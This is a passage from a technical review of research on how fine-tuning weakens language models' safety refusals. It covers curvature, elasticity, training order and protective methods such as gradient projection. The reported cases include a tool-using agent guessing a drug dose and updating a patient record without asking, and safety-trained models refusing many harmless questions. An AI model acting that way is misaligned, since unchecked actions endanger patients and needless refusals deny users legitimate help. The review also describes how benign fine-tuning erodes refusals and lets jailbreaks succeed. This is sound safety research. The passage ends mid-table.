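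With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that the damage from LoRA may depend more on curvature. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's rating fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on Samsum or GSM8K.

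These experiments test the Fisher formula but not the account of how the path bends. The researchers didn't measure curvature coupling, which they say takes too much computation, and they didn't report initial orthogonality or how the loss grew over time. A high final overlap score could come from a path that curved into the sensitive subspace or from one that headed towards it from the start. Calculating the score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so researchers can use it to flag a model before testing its refusals, but not to assess a dataset before training.

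### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety-specific directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety or general alignment training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful responses. In both cases, the weight update had about the same share of its squared length in these directions as in random subspaces of equal size, which is consistent with the update being randomly oriented relative to them.

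Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay in the main alignment directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Likewise, keeping only that part of the harmful update increased harmfulness more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, not just safety. Removing them from an update, as some defences do, therefore also tends to reduce what the model learns.

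This doesn't directly contradict low-rank sensitivity, which requires only that refusals depend on few directions. Other abilities can depend on those directions too. The two groups also define their subspaces differently, one by Fisher curvature and the other by past weight changes. But if ordinary learning relies on the same directions as safety, it is harder to believe that fine-tuning updates start out orthogonal to them, and damage could begin with the first step.

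Guo and colleagues tested whether avoiding conflicting gradients protects refusals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, after which attacks on it never succeeded, and then trained it on 100 Alpaca examples. Attacks succeeded 83% of the time after random examples and 54% after the examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, so choosing low-conflict examples helped but was far from enough. This is compatible with a bending path but doesn't demonstrate one, because a gradient can differ from a harmful one and still affect refusals directly. These runs also went far beyond the small changes that the theory describes. In the same setting, 100 Alpaca examples lowered the model's general-knowledge score on MMLU from 66% to 52%.

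Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They interpret this to mean that the pathway from recognising harm to refusing becomes more fragile during harmless training.

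Weaker refusals may cause the later rise in curvature, rather than result from it. The curvature estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks as the refusal becomes certain. If one weight sets the log-odds, the squared gradient is (1 − s)², where s is the probability of refusal. This is 0.000001 at 99.9% and 0.01 at 90%, so low curvature could mean only that refusals are nearly certain. That would also explain how a model with a very flat safety Fisher matrix can still lose its refusals, because a large enough change takes it out of the flat region.

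In another experiment, copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the first-token preference for refusing. But the final layer's activation almost completely determines that token's probabilities, so copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage occurred.

### The speed of the change

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on harmful data to find a "danger direction" in weight space, then measured how far harmless training on 5,000 Dolly examples moved the original model in that direction. The model moved quickly at first and then slowed, whereas movement towards unsafe weights should start slowly and accelerate if curvature drives the damage. The safety score fell slowly at first, from about 5 to 4 during the fast movement, and then more quickly to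 below 1 afterwards.

Safety can fall late without the weights' movement accelerating, because the refusal rate can fall slowly at first even when the log-odds of refusal fall steadily. But the experiment doesn't rule out curvature, since the danger direction may not be one of the directions in which F is largest, and a brief acceleration could be too short to see.

Random movement may still matter over long runs. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the deleted rules in their output, but could still interpret them in context for orders of magnitude longer. The time it took for the models to stop using the rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time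 it took to lose the ability to interpret them was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second.

The formula for random steps explains the slower change. Each independent step adds an expected loss proportional to η², so the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the faster change to ordinary gradient steps on fixed features, which doesn't require curvature. A curved path would also take time proportional to 1/η, so varying the learning rate can't distinguish these two explanations.

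### Drifting back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of alignment to the amount of data behind each behaviour. Pretraining uses vastly more data than alignment, and they argue that further fine-tuning therefore returns a model towards its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

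Their theorem treats the model as a compressor of three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for the new fine-tuning. If the pretraining set is k times the size of the alignment set, adding new data worsens compression of the alignment set about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining set. The theorem applies to a model trained on all three datasets together, so it does not account for the order of the stages, and real fine-tuning normally has no access to the pretraining data. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of responses, which the researchers acknowledge is the theory's main limitation. In a simple mixture where the datasets share no responses, adding new data would reduce the shares of the other two by the same factor, so alignment would be at no particular disadvantage.

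The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind of data scored higher before the reversal, but their scores then fell faster before levelling off, and ended lower. This rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Because the second stage directly opposed the first, these results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data.

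In another test, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another's responses. Imitating an earlier model always gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one, which they interpret as resistance to alignment. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and they could also arise if earlier models produced more predictable text.

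Huang and colleagues show that a pull towards pretraining is only part of the explanation. They trained models towards a behaviour, then reversed the training until the behaviour was back at its original level. After the reversal, Gemma-2-2B still gave the first stage's data a higher probability than the original model did, so it had not simply returned to its pretrained state. On BeaverTails, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model, compared with −1.152 in the reversed model whose first stage lasted 128 steps and −1.041 in the one whose first stage lasted 1,024 steps. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behaviour faster.

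Their own theory explains rebound through the model's current predictions, because the supervised fine-tuning gradient is the difference between what the model predicts and what the data contain. The theory implies that narrow safety training, such as teaching one fixed refusal, should be easier to reverse. In their experiments, safety fell faster after narrower training, even when the later stage used harmless Alpaca data. They couldn't directly measure the forces in their equations, so the results support the theory's predictions but don't confirm the mechanism.

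*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) combines elasticity with gradients. It proposes that the examples that trigger a return to pretrained behaviour are those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training answers. Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 Alpaca examples usually weakened refusals far more than 1,600 mathematics problems, which the amount of data alone can't explain. The content of the examples, and the weights they change, must matter as well.

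## Experiments that train on safety and helpfulness in both orders

Researchers who train a model on two objectives in both orders usually ask how much of the first objective survives the second stage. They pay less attention to how much the final models differ between the two orders, which the same runs also show. In some experiments, the second stage undid much of the first, but swapping the stages changed the final scores only slightly. In others, the objective trained last had a clear advantage that exact tilts can't explain.

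### Agents that act too soon

Plaut tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools and a second model generates the tools' replies. The models were unsafe to begin with, although Plaut had expected helpfulness training to make safe models unsafe, as it often does in chat. The models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of metformin for a patient without specifying an amount, and Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the record.

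Plaut therefore added a safety stage first, and the same model then asked the user for the dose. To make the training data, Plaut ran 27 language models on every task and had two judge models score the records from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Two records of the same task formed a pair if their scores differed by at least 2. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using three random splits. Each stage used DPO with LoRA, with the model from the previous stage as the reference.

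Averaging the rank-16 results over the four models and both judges gives these scores:

| Training | Helpfulness (β = 0.05) | Safety (β = 0.05) | Helpfulness (β = 0.1) | Safety (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.12 |
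| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

Plaut's persistence measure divides the part of a gain that survives by the full gap between safety-only and helpfulness-only training. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training at either value of β. Only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training at β = 0.05, and 4% at β = 0.1. Individual models varied, with safety persistence ranging from 64% to 105%. (A figure above 100% means that the helpfulness stage slightly improved safety, though Plaut suspects noise.)

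### Unequal strength can look like an effect of order

The contrast between 84% and 11% seems to show that safety training is durable in a way that helpfulness training isn't. Commuting tilts would produce the same contrast if the safety stage were simply stronger. Suppose an agent checks before acting on 25% of tasks and acts at once on the rest. A safety stage multiplies the odds of checking by 12, and a helpfulness stage divides them by 1.5. The agent then checks on 80% of tasks after safety training alone, on 18.2% after helpfulness training alone, and on 72.7% after both, in either order. If checking counts as safe and acting at once counts as helpful, safety persistence is

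(72.7 − 18.2) / (80 − 18.2) ≈ 88%

and helpfulness persistence is

(27.3 − 20) / (81.8 − 20) ≈ 12%

The two figures add up to 100% whenever both orders end at the same scores and helpfulness falls in proportion as safety rises, because the final model then loses the same share of the helpfulness gap as it keeps of the safety gap. Plaut's averages add up to 95% at β = 0.05 and 88% at β = 0.1, close to what commuting stages would give. Two equally strong, opposed tilts starting from even odds would have no such asymmetry, since each would have a persistence of 50%.

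The average final scores were also similar in both orders. They differed by at most 0.13 on either scale, while safety training alone raised safety by 1.04 at β = 0.05 and by 0.83 at β = 0.1. Training on both objectives together gave similar scores too. But similar averages don't prove that the policies are the same, and one model is a clear exception. At β = 0.05, with Qwen 3 32B as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.38 for helpfulness and 2.56 for safety when safety training came first. In the reverse order, it scored lower on both, at 0.84 and 2.19.

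The helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective. Plaut doesn't rule this out, and the averages give it some support. On its own, helpfulness training left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 for the starting models, so safety training had no gain to erase. The low helpfulness persistence mostly reflects how much safety training lowers helpfulness, whether or not helpfulness training comes first. Helpfulness training did raise the helpfulness of safety-trained models by about 0.14. It may have had less effect on the original models because they already attempted almost every task. Their remaining failures may have come from a lack of skill, which preference training can't easily supply.

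Across all training configurations, the change in safety accounted for 77% of the variance in the change in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and the slope was negative. This fits the covariance rule, which predicts that a later stage will lower the score on an earlier objective when the two scores are negatively correlated among the model's own responses to a prompt. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated in the training pairs (R² = 0.01), but those pairs came from 27 different models, and the rule depends on the correlation among responses from the model being trained.

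Some of the 27 models did well on both scales, including GPT-5.1, which one judge scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. An agent can typically score 3 on both by using its tools to find out what is safe and then acting. None of the trained models learned to do this consistently, even when Plaut trained on both objectives at once. The joint stage had far fewer pairs than the single-objective stages, which may explain this. The smaller models may also have given such careful sequences of actions too little probability for a moderate shift to make them common.

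### Predicting the final margins from single stages

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. They chose the pairs to cover different relationships:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, where the two sets of prompts barely overlap.
- Verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2, which are matters of style.
- Helpfulness and harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with clearly unsafe text.
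- Instruction-following and honesty in UltraFeedback, which tend to favour the same responses.

Every stage used DPO with β = 0.3 for one pass through the data. The researchers scored held-out pairs of responses by their margin, always measured relative to the original model.

The second round of training had effects on the first objective that ranged from a large loss to a large gain. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training after helpfulness training cut the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228 (69%). In the opposite order, helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by only 24%. In UltraFeedback, training on honesty after instruction-following raised the instruction-following margin from 8.195 to 15.114. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their signals are and which comes first.

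Their data can also test the theory directly, because they measured both objectives after every first stage. If each stage were an exact tilt, it would add a fixed amount to the log-probability gap between two given responses, whatever the starting model, because the normalising constants cancel within a pair. The margin after both stages should then equal the sum of the margins after each stage alone, in either order.

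| Objective | Own stage only | Other stage only | Sum | Final margin, trained first | Final margin, trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
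| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

The sums predict the final margins well for such a simple theory. Every final margin is within 27% of its sum, and eleven of the sixteen are within 11.5%. The 69% loss of helpfulness in HH-RLHF was almost entirely predictable, since harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 in the original model and by 0.503 in the helpfulness-trained one. A developer could estimate the damage from a planned training stage by first running that stage on the original model, if that model is available.

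The signs of the margin changes fit a version of the covariance rule for fixed pairs, in which a later stage weakens an earlier preference when its learned reward tends to be higher for the opposite response. In all eight cases, training on the other objective moved an objective's margin in the same direction whether it ran on the original model or after training on that objective. Transfer in UltraFeedback was so strong that instruction-following training raised the honesty margin more than honesty training did. Running both stages there was rather like running one reward stage twice, which pushes the policy further each time.

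The clearest failed prediction is in the verbosity and coherence runs. Verbosity training barely changed the coherence margin in the original model, but after coherence training it lowered that margin by 0.205 and reduced the share of pairs with a positive margin from 66% to 57%. These are style preferences, so the result provides little evidence about refusals, but it shows that a training stage that appears harmless on the original model can still weaken a preference learned in an earlier stage.

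The final results generally differ less between orders than they change within a run. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin reached 0.731 when trained first, then fell to 0.228 after the second stage. When trained second, it ended at 0.283. The share of pairs with a positive margin differs by at most 3.8 percentage points between orders, while the second stage lowered it by up to 10.7 points. Six of the eight objectives end with a higher margin when trained second, though the difference for verbosity is negligible. The other two are harmlessness in each of the safety datasets. Each order was run with only one random seed, so some of these differences could be noise.

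Additive margins don't prove that either stage reached its optimum, because the margins from two unfinished stages would also add up if the network's log-probabilities responded almost linearly to the weight changes. The test also covers only the responses in the pairs, so it doesn't show what the models would write.

### Changes that averages and gradients miss

Bhandari and colleagues followed each pair through the second stage to see which preferences changed, this time using the average log-probability per token so that long responses didn't dominate. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though the average fell. The quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident lost 0.093 per token, while the quarter on which it had been least confident did not change. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness pairs on which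 the model had been most confident gained the most from later helpfulness training, and the pattern in UltraFeedback was similar but stronger.

In six of the eight runs, the most confident quarter moved further than any other, sometimes up and sometimes down. This may only mean that responses that differ a lot are more sensitive to any training. It is still a concern for safety constraints, because a refusal that the model strongly prefers after one stage isn't necessarily among the most stable in the next.

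The researchers also tested whether the second objective's gradient directly opposed the first's. During the second stage, they compared the two gradients over the LoRA weights and found cosine similarities between −0.007 and +0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition and 0 means the gradients are perpendicular. They call this suggestive evidence against direct conflict and propose indirect drift or unequal signal strength instead.

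The measurement seems too insensitive to support much of a conclusion. In UltraFeedback, training on either objective greatly improved the other, so the gradients should have been aligned for at least part of the training. Yet the measured cosines were +0.004 and −0.001, no further from zero than in the runs with forgetting. Noise in small-batch gradients pulls a cosine towards zero. A small cosine can also matter, because two random directions in a space of 84 million trained parameters would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001.

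A second check compared the second stage's change to the LoRA weights with the weights at the end of the first stage. These were also nearly at right angles, probably because the first-stage weights were still mostly their random starting values, which would be nearly at right angles to the change in any case. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in one matrix of each pair and zeros in the other. For this model and rank, there are 224 adapted weight matrices, and the usual random values alone would have a total length of √(224 × 32/3) ≈ 48.9. The reported lengths after the first stage were between 48.8 and 49.4.

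### Why order can matter less than forgetting

A calculation with one small step per stage shows how a second stage can do a lot of damage while order makes little difference. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights θ, let H_A and H_B be their matrices of second derivatives, and let η be the step size. After a step on A, the gradient of B has changed to about g_B − η H_B g_A. The weights after both steps are therefore

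θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

when A comes first. When B comes first, the last term is η² H_A g_B instead. The difference between the two orders is

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

up to terms of order η³. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, builds on this formula. The damage that B does to objective A is proportional to η, because it comes from the term −η g_B, which both orders share. Halving the step size would roughly halve the damage but would cut the effect of order to a quarter.

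The order still leaves a detectable trace. Sweeney trained four language models on two kinds of text in both orders, with one ordinary gradient step on each. Given the two resulting models and the predicted difference, a projection identified which order had produced which model in 92% of cases. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing the weight of ten predicted tokens closed a median of 32% of the gap in loss between the orders. But the main experiments used only one to eight steps, and the trace faded with further training.

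Real fine-tuning stages take hundreds of steps, so the terms that the formula omits can become large. AdamW, the optimiser Plaut used, keeps running averages of past gradients. Sweeney notes that carrying such a state from step to step makes the effect of order proportional to η, not η². Small steps therefore don't guarantee that order is unimportant in ordinary fine-tuning.

### When the last stage has the advantage

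Training order also affected the results in *OrthAlign* (2025). With plain DPO, training for helpfulness and then harmlessness gave 75.1% harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 62.4%, averaging 68.7%. The opposite order averaged 64.4%, whereas exact tilts would have given the same average in either order. The paper's own method, which restricts later updates to protect earlier ones, favoured whichever objective came last, by about five percentage points for harmlessness and nine for helpfulness.

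Harmlessness and helpfulness had separate datasets here, whereas Plaut used the same tasks for both stages. Wachi and colleagues, who found similar results in either order, also used the same prompts for both. Because a network shares its weights between prompts, training on one dataset still affects the answers to prompts from the other, and that effect can depend on what the model has already learned. Separate prompts can't be the whole explanation, since the HH-RLHF runs also had them and ended with similar margins in both orders. But those margins cover only given pairs of responses, so two models can rank a refusal above a particular harmful answer by similar amounts and still differ in how often they refuse.

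Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, found that plain sequential DPO favoured the last objective. They compared it with their own method, SPO, which adds part of the first reward r₁ to the second stage. The ideal result of the second stage is

q₂(y|x) = q₁(y|x) exp([α r₁(x,y) + r₂(x,y)]/β) / Z(x)

where q₁ is the policy after the first stage, α sets how much of the first reward to add, and Z(x) normalises. The method needs no separate reward model, because the change in log-probabilities during the first stage already contains r₁. In practice, the second stage trains harder on pairs where the two objectives agree and less on pairs where they conflict. With α = 0, it is ordinary sequential DPO.

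For their main test, Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, on data they had altered to include harmless but unhelpful refusals. Since the second stage rewarded refusals that the first had discouraged, the covariance rule predicts a loss of helpfulness. The final average helpfulness reward was 1.42 with plain sequential DPO and 6.53 with SPO at α = 0.05. The harmlessness reward was 2.29 with plain DPO and 1.30 with SPO. The plain DPO model also refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions after one pass through the harmlessness data and 46% after five, while the SPO model refused none.

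When the researchers used the original data, they trained on harmlessness first. GPT-4 then preferred SPO's answers to those of plain sequential DPO about 76% of the time for harmlessness, but only 53% to 56% of the time for helpfulness. Plain sequential DPO again did worse against SPO on the objective trained first. The data and the order changed together, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the difference came from order.

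### Four preferences that should not interfere

An artificial experiment by Lou and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the covariance rule. They trained a model in four stages, each rewarding a different special token. In each stage, every preferred response contained the rewarded token, while the other tokens appeared at random in 10% of both preferred and rejected responses. Whether a response was preferred therefore did not depend on the other tokens, and exact tilts would have left the earlier tokens in place.

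| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |

Plain DPO almost completely lost the first three preferences. A plausible cause is that the pairs were fixed in advance and so didn't reflect changes in the model. After the first stage, the model should have used token 1 in most of its responses, but about 90% of the responses in the second stage's data lacked it. The model could satisfy those pairs by producing token 2 where it had learned to produce token 1, and the data contained few responses with both tokens to counteract this. Generating new pairs from the current model before each stage would test this explanation, because most of the responses would then contain the earlier token.

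Real preferences interfered with each other much less. On four attributes from HelpSteer2, SPO's win rate against plain sequential DPO was between 55% and 58% for the three attributes trained first, and 49% for the last. Complete loss of unrelated preferences may therefore occur only when each preference depends on a single token.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, report the most severe failure of sequential training, but it is weak evidence about the effect of training order. They compared their own method, which keeps earlier objectives active while adding new ones, with a version of SPO that ran 15 separate stages. The table gives averages over 16 benchmarks.

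| Model | Before training | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 52.4 | 23.1 | 14.8 |

Both orders did far worse than no training at all. Much of the fall came from tasks such as recognising spam or toxic comments, where the smaller model often scored below 10%. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, so the models had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring system could match to a label. But both models' scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, rose slightly in both orders. Tong and colleagues split the data into stages by source rather than by the 15 objectives. They ran each order only once, so the eight-point gap between orders for the Llama model could be due to chance or to which dataset came last.

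### When a stage's effect depends on its starting point

Unequal strength explains why safety outlasts helpfulness in Plaut's runs, but exact tilts give the same result in either order, even when their strengths differ. Order can matter only if a stage's effect depends on the model it starts from, as it did in Bhandari and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF runs. Harmlessness training raised the harmlessness margin by 14.1 from the original model and by 11.9 from the helpfulness-trained one. Helpfulness training raised the same margin by 1.3 from the original model and by 2.9 after harmlessness training.

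Unfinished optimisation could explain this, since no finite margin minimises the DPO loss when preferences are unanimous. Preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF seem close to unanimous, with about 95% of the harmlessness pairs ending up ranked correctly. The size of the margin then depends largely on when training stops and how quickly the starting model learns.

SPO's results suggest a similar problem. Substituting the first stage's reward into the formula shows that α = 0.05 makes the earlier tilt only 5% stronger, yet this setting raised the helpfulness reward from 1.42 to 6.53. Increasing α further, to 0.7, raised the reward only to 7.13. If the models matched the formula exactly, such an abrupt jump could happen only if a slightly stronger tilt was enough to change which responses were most likely on most prompts. Otherwise, at least one of the models was far from the optimum that the formula describes.

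## Training methods that protect an earlier constraint

Ideally, a later training stage would change the policy only as much as needed to meet both the old target and the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only for the new target. Protective methods also try to preserve the old one by holding something fixed, such as the loss on some earlier examples, a direction in the hidden states or the model's answers to earlier prompts. None of these is the refusal rate itself, so the model can refuse less often even when the method keeps that quantity steady.

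### Removing part of each update

Let a be the gradient of the loss on a protected behaviour and g the gradient of the new task's loss. A small weight change Δ alters the protected loss by about a·Δ. Gradient projection subtracts the part of g that lies along a:

g⊥ = g − [(g·a)/(a·a)] a

Suppose a network has two weights, with a = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, −2). Then g·a = −1 and g⊥ = (1.6, −1.2). With a step size of 0.1, the first-order changes are:

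| Step | Weight change | Protected loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.10, 0.20) | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Projected | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0 | −0.40 |

The projected step gives up a fifth of the progress on the new task and leaves the protected loss where it was.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to protect general ability during safety training. Its method, OGPSA, computes a gradient on each of several small reference sets. It makes these gradients perpendicular to one another, drops any that add almost nothing new, and subtracts the safety gradient's component along each of the rest. It recomputes the reference gradients every few steps. To protect refusals during later training, a developer would use refusals as the reference set and adjust the later training's gradient instead.

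An exact version exists for the idealised policies of the projection theory. Training tilts by g − bf instead of g alone, where g is the helpfulness score, f is the safety score, and b is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of f. By the covariance rule, average safety then holds steady at first. If training keeps recalculating b, it ends at the nearest policy that meets both targets. In the earlier example, where helpfulness training lowered safety from 90% to 87.9%, b starts at −0.2. Recalculating b gives 90% safe and 90% helpful answers. If b stays at −0.2, 91.1% of answers are safe by the time 90% are helpful, because the covariance shrinks during training.

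Optimisers such as AdamW can undo the projection's protection because they rescale each weight's gradient separately. On the first step they move every weight by nearly the same amount, which in the two-weight example would turn the projected step into (−0.1, 0.1) and raise the protected loss by 0.02. A reference gradient also protects only the average loss across its examples. If the refusal losses on two dangerous requests have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), so changing only the second weight can weaken one refusal while strengthening the other.

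### How well OGPSA works

Sun and colleagues trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. OGPSA used 200 reference examples for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. For comparison, they also tried a form of replay, mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data. The table shows a score for resisting two jailbreaks, accuracy on short factual questions (SimpleQA) and accuracy at following precise instructions (IFEval).

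| Model | Training | Jailbreak resistance | Factual questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 3.3% | 64.3% |
| | Safety | 95.5 | 0.5% | 51.9% |
| | Safety with replay | 73.2 | 3.5% | 56.9% |
| | Safety with OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 1.9% | 67.3% |
| | Safety | 99.9 | 0.3% | 43.3% |
| | Safety with replay | 75.7 | 4.1% | 59.2% |
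| | Safety with OGPSA | 94.5 | 3.3% | 57.7% |

On Qwen, OGPSA kept nearly all of the old ability and the new safety. On Llama, it recovered 60% of the lost instruction-following, but jailbreak resistance fell by five points and refusals of toxic prompts from real users fell from 59.4% to 45.8%. Replay protected Llama's general abilities slightly better than OGPSA did, but lost much more of the safety gain. The researchers tried only one replay mix, though, and a smaller share of general data might have diluted the safety training less.

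The factual scores should be read with some caution. Llama ended above its original 1.9%, and a method that only blocks changes can't explain an improvement. Safety training on thousands of refusals may also teach a model to decline ordinary questions. If so, part of the recovery would come from the model declining fewer questions rather than regaining forgotten facts.

Protection also depended on what the reference data covered. With SFT alone, Qwen's factual score fell to 0.8%. It was 1.2% with only the helpfulness examples as a reference and 3.7% with only the truthfulness examples.

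Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply gradient projection to reinforcement learning for safety. They report no loss of accuracy on mathematics, programming or instruction-following after training on only 40% of the human-annotated safety data in PKU-SafeRLHF, without mixing in a large amount of general data.

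### Refreshing a stale projection

A gradient describes the network only at its current weights. If the path of training curves into directions that damage the protected behaviour, as Springer and colleagues argue, a projection calculated once at the start will not prevent that damage. Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen by changing how often OGPSA recalculated its reference gradients.

| Reference gradients | SFT: jailbreak resistance | SFT: factual questions | DPO: jailbreak resistance | DPO: factual questions |
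|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 90.5 | 0.79% | 63.6 | 1.57% |
| Calculated once | 89.0 | 1.02% | 65.1 | 1.50% |
| Every 30 steps | 87.4 | 3.61% | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | – | – | 65.0 | 2.91% |
| Every 5 steps | 89.8 | 3.68% | 72.6 | 3.35% |
| Every 2 steps | – | – | 80.6 | 3.49% |

The fixed projection barely helped on factual questions, but the refreshed one worked. The results for instruction-following under DPO are less clear, since refreshing every two steps gave 59.9%, below the unprotected model's 63.2%. Projection also improved safety under DPO, which is odd because, at the same step size, a projected gradient step can't make more first-order progress on safety than a full one.

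A fixed projection can fail even without a curved path. If the model starts close to its best performance on the protected behaviour, the gradient there is near zero and gives little information about which directions matter. Suppose the protected loss is 5v², v starts at zero and each step on the new task raises v by 0.01. The first reference gradient is zero, so the projection removes nothing. After five steps, v is 0.05, the loss is 0.0125 and the gradient points along v, so refreshing the reference gradient then stops the drift. Without a refresh, v reaches 0.78 after 78 steps and the loss is about 3. This problem probably affects refusals, because a successful safety stage leaves the model close to its optimum on them.

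Sun and colleagues call the added computation typically negligible, but it depends on how often the method refreshes its two gradients. Their DPO stage takes about 78 steps, so refreshing every five steps means 32 extra gradient calculations. This adds about 40% to the gradient computation if the reference batches are as large as the training batches. Refreshing every two steps would add about 100%. The SFT stage is three times as long and needs a refresh only every 30 steps, so the increase is about 7%. Smaller reference batches reduce all of these percentages. The method also has to store two directions, each with as many numbers as there are trained weights.

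### Keeping later stages out of earlier weight directions

*OrthAlign* protects the first stage's weight change, ΔW, instead of a gradient. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of parts. Each part measures how strongly the layer's input matches a pattern v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and adds it to the layer's output in a direction u. The method then restricts the next stage's updates to output directions where σ is small.

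To decide how many directions to release, the method artificially raises the weakest strengths to the average of the strongest. It then uses 3,000 examples to measure how much this reduces the first stage's gain in log-probability on preferred safe responses. By default, it keeps at least two thirds of the gain. In one test, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3% as the number of released directions increased from 12 to 26, while helpfulness barely changed beyond 14.

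Keeping the two stages' updates in separate output directions doesn't guarantee that the second stage will preserve the behaviour learned in the first. If x is the layer's input on a dangerous request, the second stage adds ΔW₂x to the layer's output. This is perpendicular to what the first stage added, but it isn't zero, and later layers use both. The second stage would leave the layer's output unchanged only if ΔW₂x = 0. The paper's safety theorem doesn't rule out a loss of safety, because it assumes that the safety score curves upwards, so that small changes outside the protected directions can't lower it.

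The results on training order require a correction to the comparison of plain DPO given earlier. The order table prints identical scores for the two orders beside averages that differ by four points. Only the average for helpfulness first matches the scores, so the four-point gap is probably a misprint and can't serve as evidence of an order effect. The paper's main two-objective results include a run with harmlessness first on the same datasets, which supplies the missing row here:

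| Training of Llama 3 | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
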